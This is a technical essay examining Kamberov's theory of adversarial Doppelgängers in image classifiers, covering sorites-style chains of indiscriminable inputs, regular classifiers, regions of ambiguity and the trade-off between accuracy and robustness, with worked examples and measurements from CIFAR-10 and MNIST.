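Psychologists have raised a different doubt about whether chains exist. In *Perceptual matching and sorites*, Dzhafarov and Perry (2014) call a series of stimuli a "comparative soritical sequence" if neighbours appear identical and the two ends do not. They describe a widespread belief that almost any kind of stimulus can form one, but Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think that carefully collected evidence favours the hypothesis that no such sequences exist.

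Their position depends on what counts as a match. Dzhafarov and Perry (2010), in *Matching by adjustment*, consider stimuli shown in two fixed places, such as left and right. They call a set of stimuli "regular well-matched" if matching is mutual and every stimulus in one place has a match in the other. A stimulus can have more than one match only if those matches all match the same stimuli. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) includes a theorem that soritical sequences are impossible in such a set. Suppose a man adjusts the right light until it looks the same as a left light of 100, and settles on 102. If matching is mutual and unique, the match for 102 on the right is 100 on the left. A series of matches therefore goes back and forth between these two lights and never reaches 200.

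The theorem concerns best matches, whereas Kamberov's Doppelgängers also include imperfect ones. A light of 108 on the right isn't the man's best match for 100 on the left, but he may be unable to tell the two apart. So chains of Doppelgängers can exist even if every set of stimuli is regular and well-matched.

In *Three papers on phenomenal sorites*, Chen criticises the popular view that two objects are indiscriminable to someone exactly when they look the same to that person. Chen argues that, because human colour vision has limited sensitivity, this view leads to a version of the sorites that appealing to context cannot solve. Kamberov's definition, which concerns knowledge, doesn't rely on that view.

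### Avoiding the change of label

A classifier can avoid the conclusion by giving both ends of every chain the same label. Unger and Wheeler respond to the sorites in a similar way. They hold that words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing, so no series crosses from heaps to non-heaps. If chains join all pictures, a classifier that takes this approach must give every picture the same label, such as "cat", which makes it useless.

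Allowing the classifier to abstain doesn't remove the change of label, because "abstain" works as another label. Suppose the classifier labels lights below 142 "dim" and above 158 "bright", and abstains in between. Its response now changes between 141.4 and 154.2, and again between 154.2 and 168.2. Theories of vagueness that add a third category for borderline cases face the same objection, since they replace one sharp boundary with two. Kamberov warns that an "NA" label for unfamiliar data can create adversarial Doppelgängers, for example if the training data contain a picture but not its Doppelgänger, and the classifier labels the Doppelgänger "NA".

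Abstaining can still be an improvement. In this example, no "dim" light is indiscriminable from a "bright" one, because any such pair has a ratio above 1.11. If switching from "dim" to "abstain" does less harm than switching to "bright", the designer may reasonably accept two boundaries instead of one.

The label could also depend on what else the system sees. Raffman suggests that when people go through a series of shades and switch from "blue" to "not blue", they also become inclined to call the preceding shades "not blue", so they never draw a line between two neighbouring shades in the same context. *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites* follows her work in arguing that people can switch categories between the ends of a series and still judge neighbours consistently, if borderline cases behave like ambiguous items.

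Similarly, a program that labels two film frames together might label frames 499 and 500 "cat" and frames 500 and 501 "dog". But the label for frame 500 then depends on its partner, so the program doesn't classify single frames. One can treat each pair as an input, as Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest for cases where earlier stimuli affect the response. The argument then applies to a chain of pairs. If nobody can tell any pair from the next, the joint label must still change between two indiscriminable pairs.

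Randomising the response avoids a fixed boundary, but some neighbouring inputs must still be treated differently. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine Zora, who says that a number is close to 1 with a probability that rises from 0 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other. The probability has to change somewhere, though each change can be tiny. They compare this to a rusty balance near its tipping point, where one extra atom slightly raises the chance that it tips. In the chain of lights, the chance of "bright" could rise by 12.5 percentage points at each of the eight steps, or by 0.1 points at each step in a chain of 1,000 steps. Choosing the probabilities at random would not remove these differences, because each light would still have a single overall chance of the label "bright".

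The labels people receive still differ. If the classifier makes a new random choice each time, a light with a 50% chance of "bright" gets different labels on two showings half the time. A better method is to choose one cut at random and use it for every light. The cut has a 1/8 chance of falling in each of the eight gaps between neighbours, so any given neighbouring pair gets the same label 7/8 of the time. No method can do better for every pair at once. Whenever the ends get different labels, at least one neighbouring pair does too, so the eight pairs' chances of getting different labels must add up to at least 1. If the system always reports the more probable label, it again has a fixed boundary, where the probability of "bright" crosses 50%.

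### One pair in each chain

The argument proves that a chain whose ends have different labels contains at least one split pair, but it doesn't show that there are many. In the film of 1,000 frames, a classifier could split just one of the 999 neighbouring pairs. The longest chain between two CIFAR-10 pictures has 783,360 single-pixel steps and needs only one change of label. Nor does the number of split pairs in a chain show how many inputs have a Doppelgänger with a different label, since a short stretch of a chain can represent many possible pictures or very few.

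The argument also does not show that the change happens near any given photograph. If the label changes halfway through the fade from a cat to a dog, the clear photographs at either end are more than 120 stages away from the change. A classifier could correctly label a photograph of a fire engine and everything that even roughly resembles it, and change labels only among unrecognisable mixtures of pictures.

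Szegedy and colleagues found a much worse problem, since for every picture they tried, they could calculate a small change that made the classifier mislabel it. A boundary must exist somewhere between fire engines and toasters, but that doesn't explain why it should pass so close to a clear photograph of a fire engine.

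## What follows if no indiscriminable pair is labelled differently

A regular classifier never gives different labels to two indiscriminable inputs, so its label can't change along a chain. If it labels one input "cat", it gives the same label to every input connected to it by a chain, and these inputs make up its elementary set. Each class of a regular classifier therefore consists of one or more whole elementary sets. Conversely, any classifier that gives each elementary set a single label is regular, because two indiscriminable inputs always belong to the same elementary set.

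Each label that a regular classifier uses must cover at least one whole elementary set, so with p elementary sets the classifier can use at most p labels. If there is only one elementary set, a regular classifier gives every input the same label. Kamberov calls a problem with m labels well defined if some regular classifier uses all m of them, which is possible exactly when there are at least m elementary sets.

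### Counting regular classifiers

Four elementary sets can be divided into two classes in seven ways. Four of these divisions put one set in a class of its own, and three put two sets in each class. Seven is the Stirling number of the second kind S(4,2), and Kamberov gives S(p,m) as the number of regular classifiers with m classes when there are p elementary sets.

His formula counts the ways of grouping the elementary sets, regardless of which group gets which label. But by his definition a classifier assigns particular labels, so swapping "cat" and "dog" produces a different classifier. Counted that way, there are 14 regular classifiers that use both labels. In general the number is m! × S(p,m).

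Kamberov warns that regular classifiers may be very rare, and a count of the possible labellings supports him. If each of the four elementary sets contains ten inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion ways to give the forty inputs two labels, and only 14 of them are regular and use both labels. However, the count doesn't show how hard a regular classifier is to find, because training doesn't choose labellings at random and tends to produce ones in which similar inputs share a label.

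### Well-defined problems

Suppose the only lights are those with intensities from 100 to 120 and from 200 to 220, and a viewer again needs a ratio of at least 1.1 to tell two lights apart. The chain 100, 109.5, 120 spans the lower range, and 200, 210, 220 spans the upper one. The closest lights across the gap, 120 and 200, differ by a ratio of about 1.67. There are therefore two elementary sets, and sorting the lights into "dim" and "bright" is a well-defined problem. Cuts at 130 and 190 give the same classifier because no lights lie between them. But a classifier that also uses the label "medium" must give different labels to some indiscriminable pair.

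The problem is well defined only while the gap between the two ranges is empty. Adding five lights, at 131, 142, 155, 169 and 184, would join the ranges into one elementary set, and then no regular classifier could use both labels.

Kamberov's own example has no gap. He takes a single range that follows Weber's law, picks a point inside it, and assumes that the viewer can tell any light up to that point from any light above it. If the point is 150, she can tell 149.9 from 150.1 but not 140 from 149.9. This shows that a problem can be well defined without a gap, but he gives no reason to expect anyone to see this way. The example would make sense if the lamp changed colour at 150.

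In another of his examples, the inputs are all the positive and negative numbers and zero, and Weber's law holds on each side of zero. Each step in a chain changes the number by a limited ratio, so the chain never reaches zero or changes sign. The three elementary sets are therefore the negative numbers, zero, and the positive numbers. Real senses don't work like this near zero, because people can't tell a faint enough light from darkness.

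Colour metamers are a more realistic case. If two lights match when they produce the same three cone responses, each elementary set consists of all the lights that produce one combination of responses. There are infinitely many elementary sets, so the problem is well defined for any number of labels. A program that calculates the cone responses and chooses a colour name from them alone is regular. One that works directly from the strength of the light at 31 wavelengths may not be, because it can respond to differences that don't change the cone responses.

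The same reasoning applies to any transitive standard, including the strictest reading of "indiscriminable". A classifier can then always be regular if it labels stimuli only by their effects on the senses, provided there are at least as many different effects as labels.

### A test based on features

Kamberov also gives a way to show, without finding the elementary sets, that a problem is not well defined. It uses a list of features such that two inputs share a feature exactly when they are indiscriminable. If the list is finite, every classifier with more labels than the list has features has adversarial Doppelgängers.

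To prove this, we collect, for each label, the features of all inputs with that label. Each collection has at least one feature, because every input is indiscriminable from itself and so must have a feature. If no two collections overlapped, there would be at least as many features as labels. There are fewer, so two collections must share a feature. That feature belongs to two inputs with different labels, which are indiscriminable because they share it.

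The test can miss problems that are not well defined. The three greys from the earlier example have only two features, so the test rules out three labels but not two. Yet the middle grey matches both of the others, so all three form one elementary set and even two labels are too many. There are always at least as many features as elementary sets, because inputs from different elementary sets can't share a feature, but there can be many more.

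A sharper test is to link any two features that occur in the same input and count the separate groups that result. This count equals the number of elementary sets. The middle grey has both features, so there is one group and therefore one elementary set.

Either test would need a list of features for human vision, and nobody has one. No finite list exists for a continuous range that follows Weber's law. All the lights with a given feature must match one another, and every light has others that only just match it, so a slightly different light always requires a new feature.

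### Continuity and class boundaries

Kamberov also describes regular classifiers in terms of topology, the branch of mathematics that defines continuity without using distances. A topology specifies which sets of inputs are open. In Kamberov's topology, the neighbourhood of an input consists of the input and all its Doppelgängers, and a set is open if it can be built from these neighbourhoods by finite intersections and any unions. A labelling is continuous if every class is open, and then no class has a boundary in the topological sense.

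In a regular classifier, each class contains the whole neighbourhood of each of its members, so every class is open. The labelling is therefore continuous and the classes have no boundaries, as Kamberov says. He links this to a view among linguists and psychologists that natural categories have no borders, and describes the decision boundaries in machine learning as artifacts of the distances researchers use.

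A continuous labelling need not be regular. For example, a chain of six inputs in which only adjacent inputs are indiscriminable can be labelled AAABBB. The neighbourhood of input 2 is {1, 2, 3}, which is class A, and the neighbourhood of input 5 is {4, 5, 6}, which is class B. Both classes are therefore open, so the labelling is continuous and neither class has a boundary. Yet inputs 3 and 4 are indiscriminable and have different labels.

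In this chain, a labelling is continuous whenever inputs 1 and 2 share a label and inputs 5 and 6 share a label. With two labels available, 14 continuous labellings use both. None of these is regular, because the chain is a single elementary set.

Continuity fails as a test because the intersection of two open sets in a topology is also open. The neighbourhoods of inputs 2 and 4 share only input 3, so {3} is open, as if a viewer could pick out input 3 on its own. She could do that only by noticing that it matches both 2 and 4, which is indirect discrimination. Kamberov's definition of indiscriminability has to exclude indirect discrimination, but the topology he builds from that definition reintroduces it.

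On a continuous range from 100 to 200, a cut between "dim" and "bright" at 150 creates a discontinuity only at 150. Lights of 140 and 152 are indiscriminable and have different labels, but the labelling is continuous at both. It is continuous at 140 because that light is in the neighbourhood of 130, which runs from about 118 to 143 and contains only dim lights. It is continuous at 152 because that light is in the neighbourhood of 166, which contains only bright lights.

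Kamberov acknowledges in his 2024 preprint that neither member of an adversarial pair has to be a point of discontinuity. He adds that continuity and regularity coincide if the topology cannot separate indiscriminable inputs, for example when indiscriminability is transitive. The 2025 paper omits the caveat about adversarial pairs. It correctly claims that regular classifiers are continuous and that every point of discontinuity is an adversarial Doppelgänger, but a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a classifier without boundaries in this sense has no adversarial Doppelgängers.

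The reliable test uses the graph of indiscriminable pairs, which has a point for each input and a line between any two that are indiscriminable. A classifier is regular if no line joins two inputs with different labels. In the six-member chain, a line joins inputs 3 and 4, which have different labels, so its classifier is not regular.

Kamberov replaces boundaries with a distinction between typical and marginal members of a class. He adds up each input's similarity to all the members of its class. Prototypes are the inputs with the highest total, and fringe elements are those with the lowest. Suppose a class consists of two elementary sets, one with 90 pictures and one with 10, and similarity is 1 within an elementary set and 0 between them. Every picture in the larger set then scores 90, and every picture in the smaller one scores 10. The fringe pictures are an uncommon kind within their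 own class and aren't close to another class.

### All possible pictures and the pictures that occur

Whether a problem is well defined depends on which inputs it includes. If it includes every digital picture of a given size, chains of single-step changes may join them all, so that only a constant classifier is regular. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) concludes that, as images get larger, the distance from 99% of the images in a class to the nearest image outside it becomes vanishingly small compared with the typical distance between two random images. But nearly all possible images look like television static, so we can infer little about photographs from this result.

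At the other extreme, the inputs could be only the pictures in a test set. If people can tell them all apart, each picture is its own elementary set and every classifier is regular, including the undefended CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%. However, an attacker can use pictures outside the test set.

A more useful requirement is that every Doppelgänger of a photograph get that photograph's true label. A classifier can meet this requirement if photographs with different true labels are at least three steps apart in the graph of indiscriminable pairs. Suppose a chain leads from a photograph of a cat through two altered pictures to a photograph of a dog. The classifier can label the cat photograph and the altered picture next to it "cat", and the other two pictures "dog". The altered pictures are then adversarial Doppelgängers of each other, but neither photograph has an adversarial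 Doppelgänger. If only one altered picture lay between the photographs, it would be indiscriminable from both and would need both labels.

Two unrelated photographs that clearly show a cat and a dog almost certainly meet this condition, because it is hard to imagine a picture that people could mistake for either. But the frames of a slow pan from a cat to a dog don't meet it if the true label changes at some frame.

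### Distances between classes in real data

Researchers have measured separation of this kind with ordinary distances. Some had argued that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict, and one possible reason was that the classes lie close together or overlap. To check this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs).

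An attacker who can move each of two pictures by up to ε can make them identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. The last column of the table therefore gives the smallest distance between training pictures divided by 2ε.

| Data set | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
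| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value, while an attack may change each value by at most 8 steps.

These figures exclude a few pictures from two of the data sets. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 examples in SVHN, including a picture that appeared twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pictures that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy examples. No classifier can match the recorded labels of both copies of such a picture.

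They then proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are separated. Their classifier gives each input the label of the class whose closest member is nearest. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is 0.212. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by 0.031, the result is at most 0.031 from the class of cats and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class, so its label is still "cat". The same argument works for any change smaller than 0.106, half the smallest distance between classes. The scores that this classifier compares also change gradually, at a rate limited by the separation, so a robust classifier does not have to change abruptly near the data.

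An ordinary neural network can represent such a classifier. Yang and colleagues included the test pictures in the training data, which they call an unfair advantage, and their networks then labelled 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves a similar result for a simpler type of network with one hidden unit for each training picture. The network can be provably robust on every picture in a separated data set because it can act as a nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the pictures and copies the label of the closest one.

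This is much easier than labelling new pictures. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training without the test pictures, the network withstood their attack on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 44% of test pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

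### How much the separation shows

Yang and colleagues report an experiment in their appendix that suggests a less encouraging interpretation of the distances. They replaced the true labels with random ones and measured again. The smallest distance between training pictures with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 for MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 for CIFAR-10. They take the drop as evidence that the real classes are well separated, but even with random labels both distances are more than twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest picture with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476.

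So a perfectly robust classifier also exists for the randomly labelled pictures, although nobody could predict the random label of a new one. Much of the separation seems to arise because any two different photographs are far apart in ℓ∞ distance. This separation shows that robustness on a fixed set of pictures is possible, but not that the classes have a structure a network could learn.

The measurements also cover only a sample of pictures, whereas the theorem concerns every input that could occur, as Yang and colleagues point out. Adding pictures can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. That is reasonable for curated photographs, which mostly show one clear object each, but a video camera would record many more close pairs.

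Later checks broadly agree with the original measurements. *OCCAM* (2024) reports no identical pictures with different labels in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories), four among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet, and eight among 40,000 from ImageNet. Looking for identical pictures is a weaker test than measuring distances, because two different pictures can still be much closer than 2ε. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measures the distances again and notes that separation guarantees something only near the data.

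Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, calculated the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve under attack on a given set of pictures. They link two pictures with different labels if an attacker could turn both into the same picture. Any classifier must get that shared picture wrong for at least one of the two, so the lowest possible error rate is zero only if there are no links. For CIFAR-10 it was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2, where the best models with proven robustness had error rates of 60% and 80%. For MNIST it was zero at budgets of 1.52 and 2, where the best such models had error rates of 27% and 44%. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes another estimate of the minimum risk for these two data sets, which is also lower than the best defences achieved.

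The comparison with real models is somewhat unfair, since the ideal classifier has access to the labels of the pictures it classifies. But Dai and colleagues also used a well-known form of adversarial training to train a network on 1,000 pictures each of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the lowest possible error rate was close to zero, the network's error rate was about 60%, not much better than guessing among three labels. They attribute this to difficulty in fitting the training data. So at large budgets, failure to generalise does not fully explain the gap.

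The distance between classes is also not a good guide to how much perturbation to use in training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best with less than a fifth of the amount implied by the smallest distance between classes, while on a simple two-dimensional problem it was best with about twice the implied amount.

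None of these studies asked people to compare pictures. A large ℓ∞ distance doesn't guarantee that people can tell two pictures apart, since a difference in a single colour value can produce it. More seriously, the theorem treats the original label as correct for every altered picture within the budget. For MNIST it allows budgets up to about 0.368, but Tramèr and colleagues found changes within 0.3 that made people read a different digit. The classifier in the proof would keep the original label for those digits, so it would be robust only in the corrupted-instance sense.

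### Regular classifiers that are wrong

A classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers can mislabel every input. In the example with two ranges of lights, one regular classifier labels the lights from 100 to 120 "bright" and those from 200 to 220 "dim". With four equally common elementary sets, two of cats and two of dogs, there are 14 regular classifiers that use both labels. One labels all four sets correctly, four label three correctly, four label two correctly, four label one correctly, and one labels none correctly. Their average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

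If the true labels are also regular, as Kamberov assumes, a regular classifier's mistakes cover whole elementary sets. If it is wrong about a light of 105, it is wrong about every light from 100 to 120. Comparing its labels for indiscriminable inputs will never reveal the mistake, because those labels always agree. Finding the mistake requires a true label, and one for each elementary set is enough to find every mistake. Anyone who knew the elementary sets could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example of each.

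If the true labels are not regular, a regular classifier must make mistakes. Suppose a workshop must replace every lamp with an intensity above 110. Nobody there can tell a lamp at 108 from one at 112 by eye, so a regular classifier gives both the same label and is wrong about one of them. A program connected to a light meter can label both correctly, and the two lamps are then adversarial Doppelgängers. Requiring that program to be regular would stop it from using a real difference that people cannot see.

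## How many inputs are affected, and what accuracy has to do with it

One classifier may give different labels to only one pair of neighbours in a chain of 1,000 pictures, while another may do so for a pair around almost every photograph. To compare them, Kamberov defines a classifier's region of ambiguity as the set of inputs that have at least one Doppelgänger with a different label. The size of the region is the probability that a randomly drawn input falls inside it, so it depends on the classifier, the viewer and which inputs are common.

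In the earlier example, the lights run from 100 to 200, the noticeable ratio is 1.1, and the cut between "dim" and "bright" is at 150. A dim light has a bright Doppelgänger if it is above 150/1.1, or about 136.4, and a bright light has a dim one if it is below 150 × 1.1 = 165. The region of ambiguity therefore runs from about 136.4 to 165. If the intensities are spread evenly, this region contains 28.6% of the lights.

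### Label shares and entropy

Some inputs in the region are barely ambiguous. Kamberov writes p_j(x) for the share of x's neighbourhood (x and all its Doppelgängers) that has label j, counting common inputs more heavily than rare ones. The neighbourhood of 145 runs from 131.8 to 159.5, and the top 9.5 of those 27.7 units are bright, so the shares are 34% bright and 66% dim. A light of 137 is also in the region, but only 2.7% of its neighbourhood is bright.

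He then combines the shares into a single number, the conceptual entropy, H(x) = −Σ p_j(x) ln p_j(x). It is zero when the whole neighbourhood has one label and highest when the labels have equal shares. At 145 it is about 0.64 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It peaks at ln 2 nats (about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit) near 149.3, where half the neighbourhood is dim and half is bright.

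Kamberov gives the maximum entropy as 1/2 in a similar example, also with a single cut and two labels. The figure appears in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper, but two equal shares give ln 2 there too. Perhaps he wrote down each label's share at the peak instead of the entropy. Nothing else in the example depends on the figure.

Entropy can also be zero for ambiguous inputs. Suppose the classifier with the cut at 150 makes one exception and labels a light of exactly 120 "bright". Every light between 109.1 and 132 now has a bright Doppelgänger, and the region of ambiguity grows from 28.6% to 51.5% of the lights. But a single intensity has zero probability on a continuous scale, so the entropy of the added lights is still zero. Something somewhat similar may happen with pictures. Szegedy and colleagues found that calculated changes cause a network to make errors far more often than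 random noise does, which suggests that mislabeled pictures can take up very little of the space around a picture and still be easy for an attacker to find.

### The fooling rate

Kamberov defines an attack as a rule that replaces each input with itself or one of its Doppelgängers. The attack's fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label it changes. An attack can't change the label of an input outside the region of ambiguity, because all of that input's Doppelgängers share its label. The fooling rate therefore can't exceed the probability that an input falls in that region. With the cut at 150, an attacker who always picks a Doppelgänger on the other side of the cut reaches the maximum of 28.6%. One who picks at random from each light's neighbourhood changes the label only about 7% of the time.

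In Kamberov's example with the wrong entropy, the intensities can be any positive number and follow the right half of a bell curve. If the cut is at ε, the region has probability erf(wε) − erf(ε/w), where erf is a standard function for areas under that curve. No attack that this viewer would miss can affect a larger share of inputs. With w = 1.1, the probability is 7.9% for a cut at 1 and about 9.2% for the worst possible cut.

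Other classifiers lack this protection, even if they are very accurate. Suppose pictures come in elementary sets of 100 equally common pictures that nobody can tell apart, and a classifier mislabels one picture in each set. Its accuracy is 99%, but every picture has a Doppelgänger with a different label, so some attack has a fooling rate of 100%. Kamberov proves that such an attack exists whenever the region of ambiguity includes every input, but an attacker still has to find a suitable Doppelgänger for each input.

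All 100 pictures in a set share a neighbourhood, so they have the same entropy, about 0.06. But replacing the mislabelled picture with a random one from that neighbourhood changes the label 99% of the time, while replacing any other picture changes it 1% of the time. The share of an input's neighbourhood with a different label from its own is therefore more useful than the entropy for predicting how often random changes will alter its label.

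Nobody has measured a region of ambiguity for photographs, which would require people to compare enormous numbers of pictures. Replacing Doppelgängers with a norm removes the need for people, but an exact answer is still hard to compute. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

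### Two thresholds for recall

Kamberov also relates adversarial Doppelgängers to accuracy. He again considers only well-defined problems with regular true labels, so Doppelgängers always share a true label. The recall of a class is the share of its inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is, so it lies between the lowest and highest recall.

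He states his results in terms of k, the largest ratio of the probability of an input's true class to the probability of the input's neighbourhood. If k is 10, every input's neighbourhood has at least a tenth of the probability of the input's true class.

Suppose first that the classifier's recall on every class is below 1/k, and take an input that it correctly labels "cat". The correctly labelled cats together have less than 1/k of the probability of the class, while this cat's neighbourhood has at least 1/k. The neighbourhood contains only cats, so at least one of this cat's Doppelgängers must have a wrong label. The same argument works for any class, so every correctly labelled input is an adversarial Doppelgänger.

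If instead the recall for every class is above 1 − 1/k, mislabelled cats make up less than 1/k of the class's probability, so they can't fill any cat's neighbourhood. Every mislabelled cat therefore has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger, which makes every mistake an adversarial Doppelgänger. Kamberov calls a classifier with this property hypersensitive.

Suppose the intensities are spread evenly in the earlier example, where "dim" lights run from 100 to 120 and "bright" ones from 200 to 220. The light at 100 has the smallest neighbourhood. Its Doppelgängers run up to 110, which covers half the width of its class. This gives k = 2, so both thresholds are 50%. If the classifier wrongly labels the lights from 100 to 108 "bright", the recall for "dim" is 60%, and each mislabelled light has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger just above 108. If it mislabels the lights up to 112, the recall drops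 to 40%. The light at 100 is then no longer an adversarial Doppelgänger, because all its Doppelgängers are mislabelled too. But each correctly labelled dim light, from 112 to 120, is an adversarial Doppelgänger.

Neither result holds at exactly 50%. The earlier example again has k = 2, with two elementary sets of cats and two of dogs, all equally common. If everything within a set is indiscriminable, a classifier that labels one set of each animal correctly and the other incorrectly has recalls of 50% and no adversarial Doppelgängers. Kamberov's formal statement correctly requires recalls strictly below 1/k, but he introduces it with the weaker condition that they not exceed 1/k.

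### Why the thresholds say little about photographs

For photographs, k is probably enormous. Because k is the largest ratio, one unusual cat picture is enough to make it large. If at most one in a million of the cat pictures that occur is indiscriminable from that picture, k is at least a million. Separate photographs of different cats almost never look identical, so k may well be higher, unless the collection consists mostly of near-copies such as the frames of a video.

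If k is a million, the second result requires every recall to be above 99.9999%. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need the classifier to label about three million pictures of each class without a mistake. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *VanillaBench* is 99.5%. Even if every class had that recall, the result would apply only if k were below 200, meaning that any given cat picture looked the same as more than one in 200 cat pictures. With k at a million, the first result would require recalls below 0.0001%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels.

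k can also be infinite. Kamberov's example with positive and negative numbers has a bell curve centred on zero. Zero has no Doppelgängers except itself and has zero probability, so the ratio has no limit. Removing zero doesn't help, because the neighbourhoods of numbers close to zero still become as small as one likes. Suppose a classifier puts its cut at a small positive number ε instead of at zero, so it wrongly labels everything between 0 and ε "negative". Only the mislabelled numbers above ε/w have Doppelgängers on the other side of the cut. With w = 1.1, the other ten-elevenths of the mislabelled interval have none. However small ε is, and however close the accuracy is to 100%, the classifier is not hypersensitive.

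Kamberov's formal result excludes this case because it requires the probabilities of all neighbourhoods to stay above some positive minimum. His summary requires only that each probability be positive, and the example without zero shows that this isn't enough.

### When robustness costs accuracy

According to Kamberov, the only way to make a hypersensitive classifier more robust is to make it more accurate. This is true if the aim is to remove every adversarial Doppelgänger while keeping recalls above the threshold, because every mistake is then an adversarial Doppelgänger. For smaller improvements it can be false. Suppose 200 cat pictures form two elementary sets of 100, the pictures in each set are indiscriminable from one another, and two classifiers label every dog correctly. The first classifier mislabels one cat in each set, so it makes two mistakes and all 200 cats are in its region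 of ambiguity. The second mislabels three cats in one set and none in the other, so it makes three mistakes but only 100 cats are in its region. Both classifiers are hypersensitive, and the second is more robust although it is less accurate.

Counting mistakes and ambiguous inputs together avoids this problem only in part. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error rate under attack into natural error, the share of inputs that a classifier mislabels without an attack, and boundary error, the share that it labels correctly but whose label an attack can change. If an attack can replace an input only with one of its Doppelgängers, instead of with any input within a set distance, the boundary error is the probability of the part of the region of ambiguity that the classifier labels correctly. A hypersensitive classifier's mistakes are also in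 the region, so its total error under attack is the probability of the whole region. In the cat example, the total is still lower for the classifier with three mistakes.

Kamberov accepts that accuracy and robustness may conflict for classifiers with middling accuracy, or when some inputs have neighbourhoods of negligible probability. In his example with the misplaced cut, moving the cut towards zero always improves accuracy, but the share of inputs that are both mislabelled and adversarial Doppelgängers rises before it falls. With w = 1.1, this share peaks when ε is about 0.74 and accuracy is about 65%. By this measure, improving accuracy reduces robustness up to that point and increases it afterwards. If k is a million, however, "middling" covers every recall from 0.0001% to 99.9999%, so his theorems don't rule out a trade-off for any existing image classifier.

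A problem that isn't well defined can force a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the region of ambiguity. In the earlier example of lights from 100 to 200, if the true label changes at 150, a classifier with its cut at 150 is perfectly accurate but has 28.6% of the lights in its region of ambiguity. Moving the cut to 110 shrinks the region to 21% but lowers accuracy to 60%. Labelling every light "dim" removes the region entirely, with an accuracy of 50%.

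### The argument that the conflict is unavoidable

Kamberov presents his results as a challenge to the widely accepted view that better accuracy generally reduces robustness, which he quotes from *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). That study compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet. Its fitted curve puts the ℓ∞ distance of a successful attack at about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. One suggested reason is that a network has to be sensitive to small differences to tell dog breeds apart, and this sensitivity lets smaller changes alter the label. But comparing different networks can't show that making any one of them more accurate would make it less robust.

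Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and accuracy must conflict for one artificial kind of data. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each random with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean only slightly on the label's side of zero.

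Suppose each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 for label +1 and −0.03 for label −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the randomness, so the sign of the result matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on these features is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The attack hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

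No classifier can combine the advantages of both. An attacker can take an input with label +1 and a strong feature of +1, and shift its weak features to look like those of label −1. A robust classifier must still answer +1. But inputs that look just like this also occur without an attack, when the label is −1 and the strong feature is misleading, and an accurate classifier must answer −1 for those. Strong features are right 19 times as often as they are misleading, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

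More data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. This limit doesn't contradict Kamberov's results, because Kamberov assumes that indiscriminable inputs always have the same true label. In the artificial data, even identical inputs can have different labels, since the weak features of both classes can take any value. Although 0.06 is small compared with the random variation in each feature, it is the whole distance between the averages of the two classes.

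### What robust networks give up in practice

*VanillaBench* compares 186 networks built to resist attacks with standard networks. The table gives the robust networks' average accuracy on unaltered pictures, and how far it falls below that of the best standard network and that of standard networks with exactly the same architecture (arrangement of layers). In the first three rows, only some of the robust networks have an exact match.

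| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Average accuracy | Gap to best standard network (points) | Gap to same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
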